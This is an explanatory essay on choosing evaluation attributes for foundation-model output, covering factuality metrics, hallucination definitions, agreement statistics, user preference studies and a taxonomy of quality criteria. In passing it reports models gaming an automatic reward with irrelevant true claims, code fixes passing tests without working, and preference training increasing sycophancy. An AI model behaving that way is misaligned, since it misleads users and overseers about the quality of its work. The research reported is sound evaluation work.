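# What makes an attribute worth measuring when judging the output of foundation models

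## What is an evaluation attribute, and what three properties should it have?

An evaluation attribute is a quality used to judge an AI model's output, such as factuality, helpfulness or harmlessness. Researchers use scores on these attributes to compare models, and developers use the scores to train new ones.

Most of the models in question are foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, such as BERT or GPT-3. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete in itself and serves as the base for more specialised systems. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of a state law that uses much the same definition but also requires the model to be "designed for generality of output".

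That generality makes the output hard to grade. A program that sorts email into spam and not spam has one correct label for each message, so its mistakes can be counted. A request to write an email has no single correct answer. Even a factual prompt can have many right answers, such as "Name a river", which *Generation Space Size* (2025) contrasts with the narrower "Name a river in Brazil". For open-ended requests, it is often hard to say how wide the range of acceptable answers is. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) notes that the traditional method of comparing the output with a reference answer often fails on such tasks because many different outputs may be equally valid. So judges ask narrower questions, each about one attribute, such as whether the statements are true or whether the text could hurt anyone.

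### Attribute, metric, instrument and assessor

Writers on evaluation often confuse an *attribute* with three other things. In a short biography written by a model, for example, one attribute is factuality, the extent to which the biography's statements are true.

A *metric* is a rule that turns the text into a number. *FActScore* (2023) introduced one that many later researchers adopted or adapted. It splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry a single piece of information, checks each against a chosen source of knowledge, and calculates the fraction that the source supports. If the biography contains twenty atomic facts and the source supports fifteen, the score is 0.75. This score measures the attribute imperfectly. A true statement that the source omits counts as a failure. Every fact also carries equal weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025)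 states explicitly, so a wrong cause of death lowers the score only as much as a wrong middle name.

The *instrument* is everything used to produce the score: the guidelines defining what counts as a fact, the raters, the source they consult, the scale and the rule for combining their answers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat choosing raters as part of building the instrument. Their example is text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the linguistic patterns, members of the groups have experience that outsiders lack, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training. Each choice could produce different scores under the same attribute name.

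An *assessor* is the person or program that does the scoring, in this case the rater who reads the biography and checks its claims. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a scheme from Meta for documenting evaluations, lists domain experts and crowdworkers alongside programs that compare text with a reference, tests that run code, and language models that act as judges.

Changing the source of evidence can change a metric's results even when the attribute and formula stay the same. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one base model with five published methods for making models more factual. They scored the outputs with VeriScore, a metric in the same family as FActScore that checks claims against web search results. They then rechecked the claims in the models' biographies of people against each person's Wikipedia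 article. The share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the methods that produce long outputs, and the ranking of the methods changed.

The scores also depended on how the researchers treated answers with no checkable claims. One method often produced such answers, and on one set of prompts it scored 0.101 if the researchers counted them as zero and 0.781 if they left them out. Amatya and colleagues call such scores "mere proxies for factuality", which seems right because changing the evidence source moved the scores more than changing the training method did.

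### The three properties in the IBM survey

The three properties come from *Foundation Model Sherpas*, an IBM Research survey by Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues (February 2024). Developers train foundation models to reproduce a large body of text or other data, which doesn't guarantee output that suits a user's preferences for a particular task. The survey catalogues "sherpas", human or machine, that guide a model towards such output. Some update the model, help with prompts, supply knowledge or manage the workflow. Others, called assessors, evaluate the output along one or more attributes, and other parts of the system act on the result. In some search procedures, for example, an assessor scores half-finished solutions, and the component that runs the search decides which of them to pursue.

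Developers can also use assessors' ratings to change the model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a person doesn't have to judge every answer.

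A badly chosen attribute can therefore do more harm than producing a misleading ranking. One of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested used an automatic reward that rose with the number of supported claims, whether or not they addressed the prompt, so it rewarded true but irrelevant statements. In their run, 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained such statements. The other methods that produce long text led to them at least as often, so the figure is weak evidence that the reward caused them.

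Bhattacharjya and colleagues say in a single sentence that attributes should "ideally" be pertinent to users' values for the task, clearly defined, and measurable. They do not define these three terms, argue for them, or discuss an attribute that has two of the properties but lacks the third. That is forgivable in such a broad survey, and the list is not unusual, since decision analysts had drawn up similar ones long before.

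Pertinence is the degree to which an attribute reflects what users value in the task. Factuality, for example, can be pertinent to a medical answer and irrelevant to a limerick. An attribute is clearly defined if two careful readers would look for the same thing, and measurable if some instrument gives scores that track it.

The survey sorts attributes into generation quality, which includes task performance, and trustworthiness. It names a metric or assessment method for many of them.

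| Attribute | Metric or method in the survey |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model |
| Coherence | BLEU or ROUGE, which count word overlap with a reference text |
| Relevance or context awareness | BERT score, a measure of similarity in meaning, or mutual information |
| Ambiguity | Accuracy |
| Whether code works | Running it: "execute or fail" |
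| Harmfulness or toxicity | Crowdworkers' preferences |
| Factuality | Comparison with a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts |
| Consistency | A compatibility score across the model's answers to related questions |
| Uncertainty | The confidence a model states, or how much its answers vary when the prompt is paraphrased |
| Hallucination | Factuality measures, for output that conflicts with established facts |
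| Bias | None |

The survey gives standard metrics for the attributes of language quality, though some fit poorly, while for trustworthiness it mostly cites one or two example systems. It also records whether the assessments in the systems it reviews came from human feedback, the direct judgment of a foundation model, or formal reasoning. Bhattacharjya and colleagues consider foundation models' judgments less credible than formal reasoning and would like to see more formal assessors.

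### What goes wrong when one property is missing

"Execute or fail" is about as clear and measurable as an attribute can be. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, uses a similar attribute, whether a model's fix passes automated tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes a study in which four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure accounts for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted.

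The complaint was often about code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions, so these users valued more than passing the tests. But some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and in those cases the tests had failed to measure whether the code worked. The models also had a single attempt with no feedback, and the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the frontier, so the rejection rate may have changed a good deal since. Whatever the exact rate, code can pass the tests and still not be what a maintainer wants.

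Hallucination has the opposite problem. Users care about it and researchers often measure it, but researchers do not agree on what it is. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1912", but only four had done so in their own work.

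An evaluation may count a wrong answer with a warning the same as a wrong answer without one, although only the second gives the reader no reason to check. When Kim and colleagues re-tested existing methods for detecting hallucinations, the methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks what the figure measures when a developer reports that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Readers can't tell without the definition of hallucination behind it.

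Faithful reasoning lacks measurability. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the chain is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to catch mistakes, and it is clear enough to define in a sentence. But nobody has a record of the model's underlying reasoning to compare the text with. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) concludes that no gold-standard metric exists and that human raters are unlikely to help, since they would have to judge a process they cannot see.

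Researchers resort to proxies to measure faithfulness. One test removes from the model the knowledge that a reasoning step relies on and checks whether the answer changes. The test yields a well-defined number, but that number may not track faithfulness closely. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) measures how far the proxies agree with one another and leaves their validity open.

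### How to read correlation and agreement scores

Much of the evidence about assessors comes from comparing one assessor's scores with another's, usually a model's with a person's. Two kinds of statistic are common in these comparisons, and they measure different things.

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A value of 1 means they move together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means one tends to rise as the other falls. Scores can correlate perfectly without being equal, as when one teacher always marks one grade lower than another. A constant difference like this doesn't affect how models rank, but it can change who passes a threshold, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, separately checks whether model and human agree on who passes.

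Agreement scores measure how consistently two assessors give the same verdict. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high. If two raters each label 90% of outputs harmless at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. A chance-corrected score, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, resets the scale so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which model and experts agreed on 80% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.59. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though these labels are only a convention.

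*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applies both correlation and kappa to 54 language models that scored answers against a reference. Thirty-six of the models reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. To show how the two statistics can differ, the paper describes a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45.

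Neither statistic shows that the assessors are measuring the right thing, since two raters who both mistake length for quality will agree closely. A kappa also needs a comparison, ideally the agreement between two people on the same material. Amatya and colleagues provide this for their factuality metric, VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand and agreed on 78% (kappa 0.50), while VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% (kappa 0.65). The comparison probably favours VeriScore, because a consensus corrects some of each annotator's mistakes. VeriScore also erred mostly by rejecting claims it should have accepted. Where the two annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its factuality scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

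## How can one tell whether an attribute matters to users?

Pertinence depends on what users value. That can mean what they say they want (which economists call stated preferences), what they reward when they rate answers or choose between them (revealed preferences), or what they find serves them once they have had time to think and have seen the consequences.

What users say they want and how they rate answers can each mislead about which attributes matter to them. Suppose someone asks a model to review her business plan. She says she wants frank criticism, but she gives the higher rating to an answer that praises the plan. A year later the business has failed and she wishes she had heard the criticism, so her stated preference was a better guide than her rating. A stated preference would be less reliable for someone who asks for short answers out of habit but learns more from long ones.

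Researchers can collect stated preferences with a survey, and developers gather revealed preferences in bulk to train models. Preferences on reflection are harder to observe because someone has to return to the users later or help them think more thoroughly at the start.

### Whose values count

Bhattacharjya and colleagues mention only users' values, but deployers and third parties also have a stake in the output. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product, pays for the computing and is responsible for the mistakes. Third parties can be harmed by text they never asked for, such as a defamatory article or instructions for a crime.

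Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found such a conflict among seven datasets of choices between answers. In the data from LMArena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points at equal length. The votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, by contrast, annotators were 14 points less likely to choose answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

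A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory signals. The conflict was easy to fix in this case. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, which improved safety by 37% on a standard test of reward models with no loss in overall performance.

Users also differ in which attributes they value. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two Reddit comments received more net votes in 45 communities. They chose 19 attributes in advance, including politeness, humour and values such as tradition and security, and the model learned how heavily each community weighs them. A forum for historians' answers favoured long comments, a forum for stories of malicious compliance favoured sarcasm, and support groups favoured empathy. The weights may not apply to AI output, because people wrote these comments, but they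 suggest that one set of priorities is unlikely to suit every group of users.

Users' votes are good evidence about clarity or humour, because a bad answer affects the voters themselves, but they are poor evidence about harm to others. To learn whether an attribute matters to third parties, an evaluator has to ask them or someone who represents them.

### Asking people for their objectives

The obvious way to find out which attributes matter to users is to ask them what they want. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can answer such a question about their own decisions. They asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. They then showed the students a master list of about 30 possible objectives and asked them to tick the relevant ones. The students matched the ticked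 items to their own lists, which revealed the objectives they had left out.

| | Degree programme | Degree programme, ranked a week later | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, the students left out slightly more than half of what they later called relevant. The internship students did no better, although they were making the decision at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through.

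The importance ratings suggest that the students had not merely forgotten trivial objectives or ticked extra boxes to look thorough. On a nine-point scale, the internship students gave the omitted objectives an average of 6.8, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed and 2.9 for a decoy that the researchers had added. In the second study, the students ranked their ten most important objectives a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five percent had not listed the objective they now ranked first.

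A master list may still create some of the preferences it seems to uncover, since an item can sound important once someone has suggested it. Bond and colleagues also did not test whether the omissions led to worse decisions. But the students matched ticked items to their own lists generously, so the estimate of what they forgot is conservative.

Keeney had found the same problem in business. In the 1990s he interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software about what the new company should achieve, and combined their answers into 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 36% of them. The group then agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted, though this is weaker evidence than if each executive had endorsed the items separately. The interviews also covered customers, shareholders and society, but only six of the 12 executives named any objective for customers,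 and only one named any for society. A company that asks its managers which attributes matter could easily miss those that matter to other people.

An open question such as "what do you want from this assistant?" will miss much of what matters to users. It is better to collect answers from many people, including some outside the company, merge them into a list and ask users to mark what applies to them. Users who read the list will consider things that had slipped their minds, which brings their stated preferences closer to the ones they would have on reflection.

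### Asking researchers

Benchmark designers have often relied on other researchers to decide what matters. An influential early example is HELM, a Stanford benchmark that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They objected that most benchmarks scored little besides accuracy, and they drew 32 candidate qualities from the main AI conferences' calls for papers, ranging from accuracy and fairness to creativity, emotional intelligence and user experience.

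They then kept the qualities that they could score from a model's output without knowing how its developers built it or where people would use it. That left seven: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and speed. They later added training cost and environmental impact for models whose developers had published the information.

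How widely researchers cared about a quality had little to do with whether it passed the filter. Liang and colleagues sorted the conferences into nine groups. User experience appeared in the calls for papers of six groups and toxicity in those of two, but only toxicity passed, because measuring user experience requires knowledge of the social setting. The choice was reasonable for a benchmark that had to run on 30 models, and the paper lists what it leaves out. An attribute's presence in HELM is therefore evidence that researchers studied it and could measure it in 2022, but not that users valued it. Liang and colleagues suggest that polling larger and more diverse groups than academics might improve the list.

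### Inferring attributes from choices

Another approach is to infer the attributes behind choices people have already made. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, took 18,319 votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. They kept only conversations in English with a single question and a clear winner.

For each vote, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the question, both answers and the winner, and asked it for the likely reasons. It produced 4,469 differently worded reasons and, at the researchers' request, merged similar ones into 230 categories. The researchers dropped every category that applied to less than 1% of the votes, which left 21. The most common were clarity, which GPT-4o gave as a reason for 48% of the votes, thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%).

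Clarity, the most common reason here, is not among HELM's 32 candidate attributes. The reasons also varied by topic, with humour and engagement rare for questions about computing but common for questions about the arts. So the votes can suggest attributes that researchers overlook and show which tasks each attribute matters for.

The paper's method never compares one person with another, so it doesn't support the larger claim that the 21 categories capture over 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. The paper also describes the 89% as a share of the distinct reasons and as a share of the dataset. It most likely means a share of the dataset, because by the paper's own counts only about 62% of the distinct reasons fall into the 21 categories.

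Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's explanations of the votes with 50 people, who saw a question, two answers and the winner, and ticked the reasons why "most people" would prefer it. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. This shows that people find the model's explanations plausible, but not that the explanations match the voters' own reasons, because nobody asked the voters. Training a small model on the votes labelled "concise" gave better evidence. Its answers became about 60% shorter, so the label reflected a real pattern in the votes.

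The final list has no category for safety or harmlessness, but users may still care about safety. The category could be missing because the prompt asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons and because the 1% cutoff removes anything that comes up rarely, however much it matters. A list built this way is a poor guide to attributes that prevent rare disasters.

Movva and colleagues estimated how attributes affect votes without asking a model to guess why anyone voted. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such differences into a few recurring components. On average, four of 32 components were active for any pair of answers. A language model described each component in words, such as "uses emojis", based on the pairs where it was strongest. The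 researchers looked at the votes only after this step, to estimate how much each component raised or lowered an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

An attribute may be missing from the results because people don't care about it or because the answers never differed on it, and this order of work separates the two reasons. The datasets PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate the second. Their collectors gave people the same instruction to talk about their values, but the answers in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. The answers in Community Alignment differed in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment, because the collectors had asked one model for four answers with diverse values. Votes on the PRISM answers could reveal little about an attribute that didn't vary among them.

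Movva and colleagues also compared their results with explanations that some voters had written. The explanation matched at least one of the four active components in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive components picked at random. The components captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same votes. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so their results have little bearing on how much users value accuracy.

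A list of attributes can predict choices fairly well without being the right list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to compress a preference dataset into written principles, such as a preference for concise answers. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on three datasets. A language model that followed the principles reproduced about 65% of the choices the researchers had held back, compared with 50% for guessing. Lists with quite different principles did about equally well.

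The principles also did not fully determine the language model's choices. When the researchers replaced the model with a simple majority vote among the principles, the two procedures agreed on only 73% of cases. Such lists are useful for suggesting attributes to users, but a list that predicts well doesn't establish which attributes the users had in mind.

More recent work improves the extraction step. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), several model judges compare items in pairs and explain their choices, and a statistical model combines the explanations. In tests, this method recovered the relevant features better than asking a strong model directly. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies methods like those of Movva and colleagues to choices made by models. The resulting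 attributes reflect what influences the models' choices, so someone still has to check that they matter to users.

### Do people reward what they say they value?

PRISM collected stated and revealed preferences from the same people, so the two can be compared directly. It recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries in late 2023. Each person first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various attributes of AI answers were to them. They then held up to seven conversations, some on topics of their choice and others about their values or a controversial subject. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening prompt and the participant rated every answer. Afterwards, the participant rated their favourite answer on the same attributes and said how much each attribute had counted in the choice.

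Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 participants. Of the seven attributes they studied, participants gave the highest average importance to helpfulness (90), factuality (89) and fluency (87), followed by safety (81), diversity of viewpoints (76), creativity (70) and agreement with their own values (54).

To see which features went with higher ratings, the researchers computed 12 features from the text of each answer. Seven were proxies for the surveyed attributes. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety they counted phrases such as "be careful". The other five, including length, measured things the survey had not asked about. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from the same participant, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where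 it appeared on the screen. The table shows how much the rating, on a 100-point scale, changed with an increase of one standard deviation in some of these features.

| Feature of the answer | Surveyed attribute it stands for | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as broken-off sentences | Fluency | +1.58 |
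| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association. Together, the five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did.

People may have preferred longer answers for reasons other than length itself. The collectors had told the models to stay under 50 words, and half the answers had 57 words or fewer, so an extra sentence could add real content. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, though nobody checked whether they were. Readers may have inferred other qualities from length, as they may also do from a confident tone. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the association with length remained but was only a third as large.

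Chen and colleagues then tested whether people reward what they say they value. If they do, someone who ranks safety unusually high should give more credit for cautious wording than other people do. On average across the seven attributes, ranking an attribute one standard deviation higher raised the weight on its proxy by only 0.09 rating points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Helpfulness was a partial exception, as people who called it more important rewarded relevance to the prompt somewhat more.

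A result like this is only weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because the proxies were poor. Cautionary phrases had almost no relation to how safe participants found an answer, and numbers and capitalised words had almost none to how factual they found it, so a participant could care a great deal about factuality and still be indifferent to capital letters. The conclusion would fit an argument psychologists have made since the 1970s, that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgments and often offer a plausible theory instead.

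So the researchers replaced the proxies with other people's perceptions. They split the participants randomly into two halves, averaged one half's ratings of how factual, safe or creative each model's answers were, and used these averages to analyse the other half's ratings. The link between people's priorities and their ratings rose from near zero to 0.93 points. People who gave factuality a high priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that the other half had found factual. The link vanished when the researchers deliberately mismatched the attributes, for instance by pairing a priority for factuality with a model's reputation for creativity, so general quality can't explain the whole result.

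The stated priorities were therefore more informative than they had seemed when measured with the proxies. Still, 0.93 points is small when one person's ratings of the answers to a single prompt typically spanned 52 points. Averages over many people are also less noisy than features of a single answer, which could account for part of the improvement. And the models' reputations for different attributes were closely correlated, so the data contain limited information about any one attribute.

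The weight on length is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because the survey never asked about length. When participants raised the subject themselves, their words matched their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and their priorities among the seven broad attributes did not predict this difference. About 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. These percentages are probably too low, because the researchers found the requests with text rules that missed most of the indirect ones. People seem able to report a concrete preference when the subject comes up, but a question about "helpfulness" doesn't seem to bring it up.

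The reasons participants gave for their choices are harder to interpret. These reasons closely matched their ratings of the favourite answer on the same attribute, but had little relation to the measured features of the text. Participants gave both the reasons and the ratings after the conversation ended, so they may have remembered why they chose the answer or constructed a reason to fit the choice they had already made. An experiment that varied factuality and length independently, and asked people about both beforehand, could distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

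### Individual or pooled preferences

If people differ in what they value, an evaluator might need a separate set of attributes for each person. Chen and colleagues tested how much personal information helps to predict which of two answers someone will rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike predicted 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information, such as a participant's written feedback on other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Participants' stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and demographic data made the predictions slightly worse. A better statistical model that used no personal information improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

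Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants, especially in the weight they gave to length. But the typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights. Separate estimates from two halves of each person's conversations were almost uncorrelated.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation by bringing back 530 PRISM participants, two years after the original study, to talk with four versions of a model without knowing which was which. The first was a standard model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. They trained the second on the preferences of all PRISM participants together, and the third on the same data with an added component for each individual. The fourth was a standard model with a description of the user in its instructions.

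On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the standard model and the individual version 5.78 points above it. Individual training thus added about one and a half points over pooled training, and when participants ranked the models instead, the difference between these two versions was too small to distinguish from chance. The version with a written description did worse than the standard model, largely because its answers were shorter.

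The two studies agree, but they use the same participants and short histories, so they are not independent. Kirk and colleagues also used a small model that is now far behind the best models. Longer histories and stronger models could make personal preferences more useful.

The task is a better starting point than the individual for choosing attributes. Chen and colleagues found that the weight of most features varied at least as much between conversations as between people. Vodrahalli and colleagues found large differences between topics.

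*PRISM-X* also offers some evidence about what people prefer on reflection. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of a good AI model, and 92% agreed that the description still reflected their wishes. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, but fewer than half took the chance to edit them, and most edits were small. Their habits changed far more over the same period, with the share who used language models every day rising from 5% to 32%.

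Users gave higher ratings to answers with traits that few people would ask for. According to a model judge, training on preferences made answers more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) and more inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user. At equal length, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating about two points higher, compared with about five points for concrete, specific content. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects, which an experiment of under an hour could not measure. A developer who chose attributes only from such ratings would treat flattery as a merit.

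Revealed preferences also vary with how they are measured. The model participants rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for 72% of the time. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched their explicit judgments only 30% to 39% of the time. Time spent with a model is therefore a doubtful substitute for asking users which model they prefer.

Another shortcut is to simulate users. When GPT-4o simulated the participants, it recovered the overall order of the models almost perfectly. But given a person's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40% of the time, while the participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time.

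### A test of pertinence

Surveys and votes produce candidate attributes, but an evaluator still has to decide which to measure. Bond and colleagues point out that someone who overlooks an objective may ignore information that would distinguish the options. This suggests asking whether learning an attribute's score would change a user's decision, such as which model to use, whether to check an answer before acting on it, or whether to discard it. If no plausible score would change any decision, the attribute is not pertinent to that task.

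An attribute matters to users if learning its value would give them reason to act differently. A patient who learns that a quarter of the statements in a medical answer lack support has good reason to check the answer or look elsewhere, so factuality matters in that case. The same score for a limerick would change nothing. Length usually fails this test for someone who has already read the answer, because they can see how long it is, however much it influenced the rating. It could pass for a designer who needs text that fits on a small screen.

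The user should assume that the score is accurate, since a number labelled "safety" can sway people whether or not it measures safety. The question should also cover bad scores that no current model receives. If all available models are equally safe, safety won't affect the choice between them, but a user might well abandon a model that became dangerous.

People can be wrong about what they would do, so testing whether a score changes users' decisions is better than asking them whether it would. An evaluator could show the score to a random half of users and compare the two halves' decisions. None of the studies above did this. If the output could harm third parties, the evaluator should also ask those people whether a bad score ought to stop the deployer from releasing the model, even if users would keep using it.

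## What counts as a clear definition?

Once an evaluator has decided that an attribute matters to users, she has to define it, and a name is rarely enough. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single attributes, under 204 different names. When the researchers grouped the evaluations that seemed to assess the same thing, 71 distinct attributes remained.

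The grouping was hard because the papers explained little. For 279 of the 478 evaluations, they gave no definition, for 311 they left out the question the raters answered, and for 98 they did not even name the attribute.

Specialists often could not tell what a paper had measured. Before the final round of annotation, nine of the researchers separately read ten other papers and recorded which attributes each evaluation assessed. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.12, or 0.25 among the five who agreed most. The test was strict, because an annotator could match one name to several attributes, and the researchers improved their guidelines afterwards. Still, the figure of 71 is approximate, and someone who sees only the word "fluency" above a column of scores has even less information than the annotators had.

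*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers from 2020 that report fluency scores. Yu and colleagues wrote little more than that raters judged "the question fluency". Van de Cruys defined fluent text as grammatical and syntactically well formed. Pan and colleagues required that it follow the grammar and also that it "accords with the correct logic". "Seven is heavier than Tuesday" is fluent by Van de Cruys's definition but not by Pan's. A stiff but correct sentence would satisfy both, though many readers would not call it fluent. If all three papers reported that a new system improved fluency, each could be describing a different improvement.

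Papers also use different names for the same attribute. In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft found four papers that all measured how useful a text is for completing a task, but called it "dialogue efficiency", "usefulness", "task completion" and "productivity". A reader who searched for one of these names would miss the evidence in the other three papers.

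### Defining an attribute by what makes a system better

The Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET) is meant to give such evaluations a common vocabulary. It contains 111 attributes, drawn largely from the 165 papers above and two samples of 60 newer ones. Belz, Mille and Thomson recorded what researchers measure without trying to decide what they should measure.

To identify the attribute behind an evaluation, the taxonomy uses the question "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" In one of its examples, researchers timed eight people's conversations with a computer as they booked flights. In another, researchers timed 200 people's web searches with two search algorithms. The experiments differ in almost every detail, but both treat a system as better if people finish their tasks faster with it, so they assess the same attribute, which the taxonomy lists as task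 completion speed.

This answer leaves out procedure, which Belz and colleagues divide into two parts. The *evaluation mode* covers whether the assessment is objective or subjective, whether raters see one system's output or compare several, and whether the evaluation assesses the output itself or its effect on something else, such as a user's performance. The *experiment design* covers the remaining details, such as the number of raters and the scale. An attribute plus a mode gives a measure, and a measure plus a design gives a complete evaluation method. Two well-run evaluations of the same attribute can differ in mode and design but should usually agree about which of two systems is better.

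Anyone defining a new attribute has to decide what to compare the output with, which the taxonomy calls the frame of reference. A rater can judge grammaticality from the output alone, but also needs the original text to judge whether a paraphrase preserves its meaning. Judging similarity to a target answer requires that answer, and judging factual accuracy requires a source of facts from outside the system.

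She also has to decide what type of quality it is. *Correctness* attributes count errors, so a perfect output has none. *Goodness* attributes, such as fluency, have a better and a worse end but no clear maximum, because a text without mistakes could still read more smoothly. For *features*, the better end depends on the task. A simplified news article should be less complex, while a story may benefit from more complexity. Brevity and caution are also features, though evaluators often treat them as good in themselves, so the definition should specify how much of them the task calls for.

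Finally, she decides whether the attribute concerns the output's form, content or both, and fills in one of 16 templates, such as "A better system produces [texts] with fewer [errors]".

Suppose a booking site wants a model to turn hotel descriptions into short highlights that "cover the main selling points". Belz and colleagues show that this vague requirement combines several attributes. The last column of the table defines each one in the style of their templates.

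| What the site wants | Compare the output with | Type | Concerns | A better system produces... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights include what matters | The hotel description | Goodness | Content | highlights that include more of the important selling points |
| Highlights include nothing else | Nothing | Correctness | Form and content | highlights with fewer statements that are not selling points |
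| Readers understand the highlights | Nothing | Goodness | Form and content | highlights that are clearer |

A summary that lists every selling point but also mentions the long walk to the city centre would score well on the first row and badly on the second. A single score for "coverage" would hide the difference. Someone still has to decide which selling points are important, but the company can now settle that by itself, for instance by writing a list.

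An evaluator should also check that the question she asks raters matches the definition. When the two differ, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what raters answer. In 2018, Novikova and colleagues reported scores for "naturalness", but they had asked raters, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" A native speaker could ask whether your bank account is overdrawn, but that would be unnatural in the middle of a recipe. The taxonomy therefore lists this attribute as native speaker likeness.

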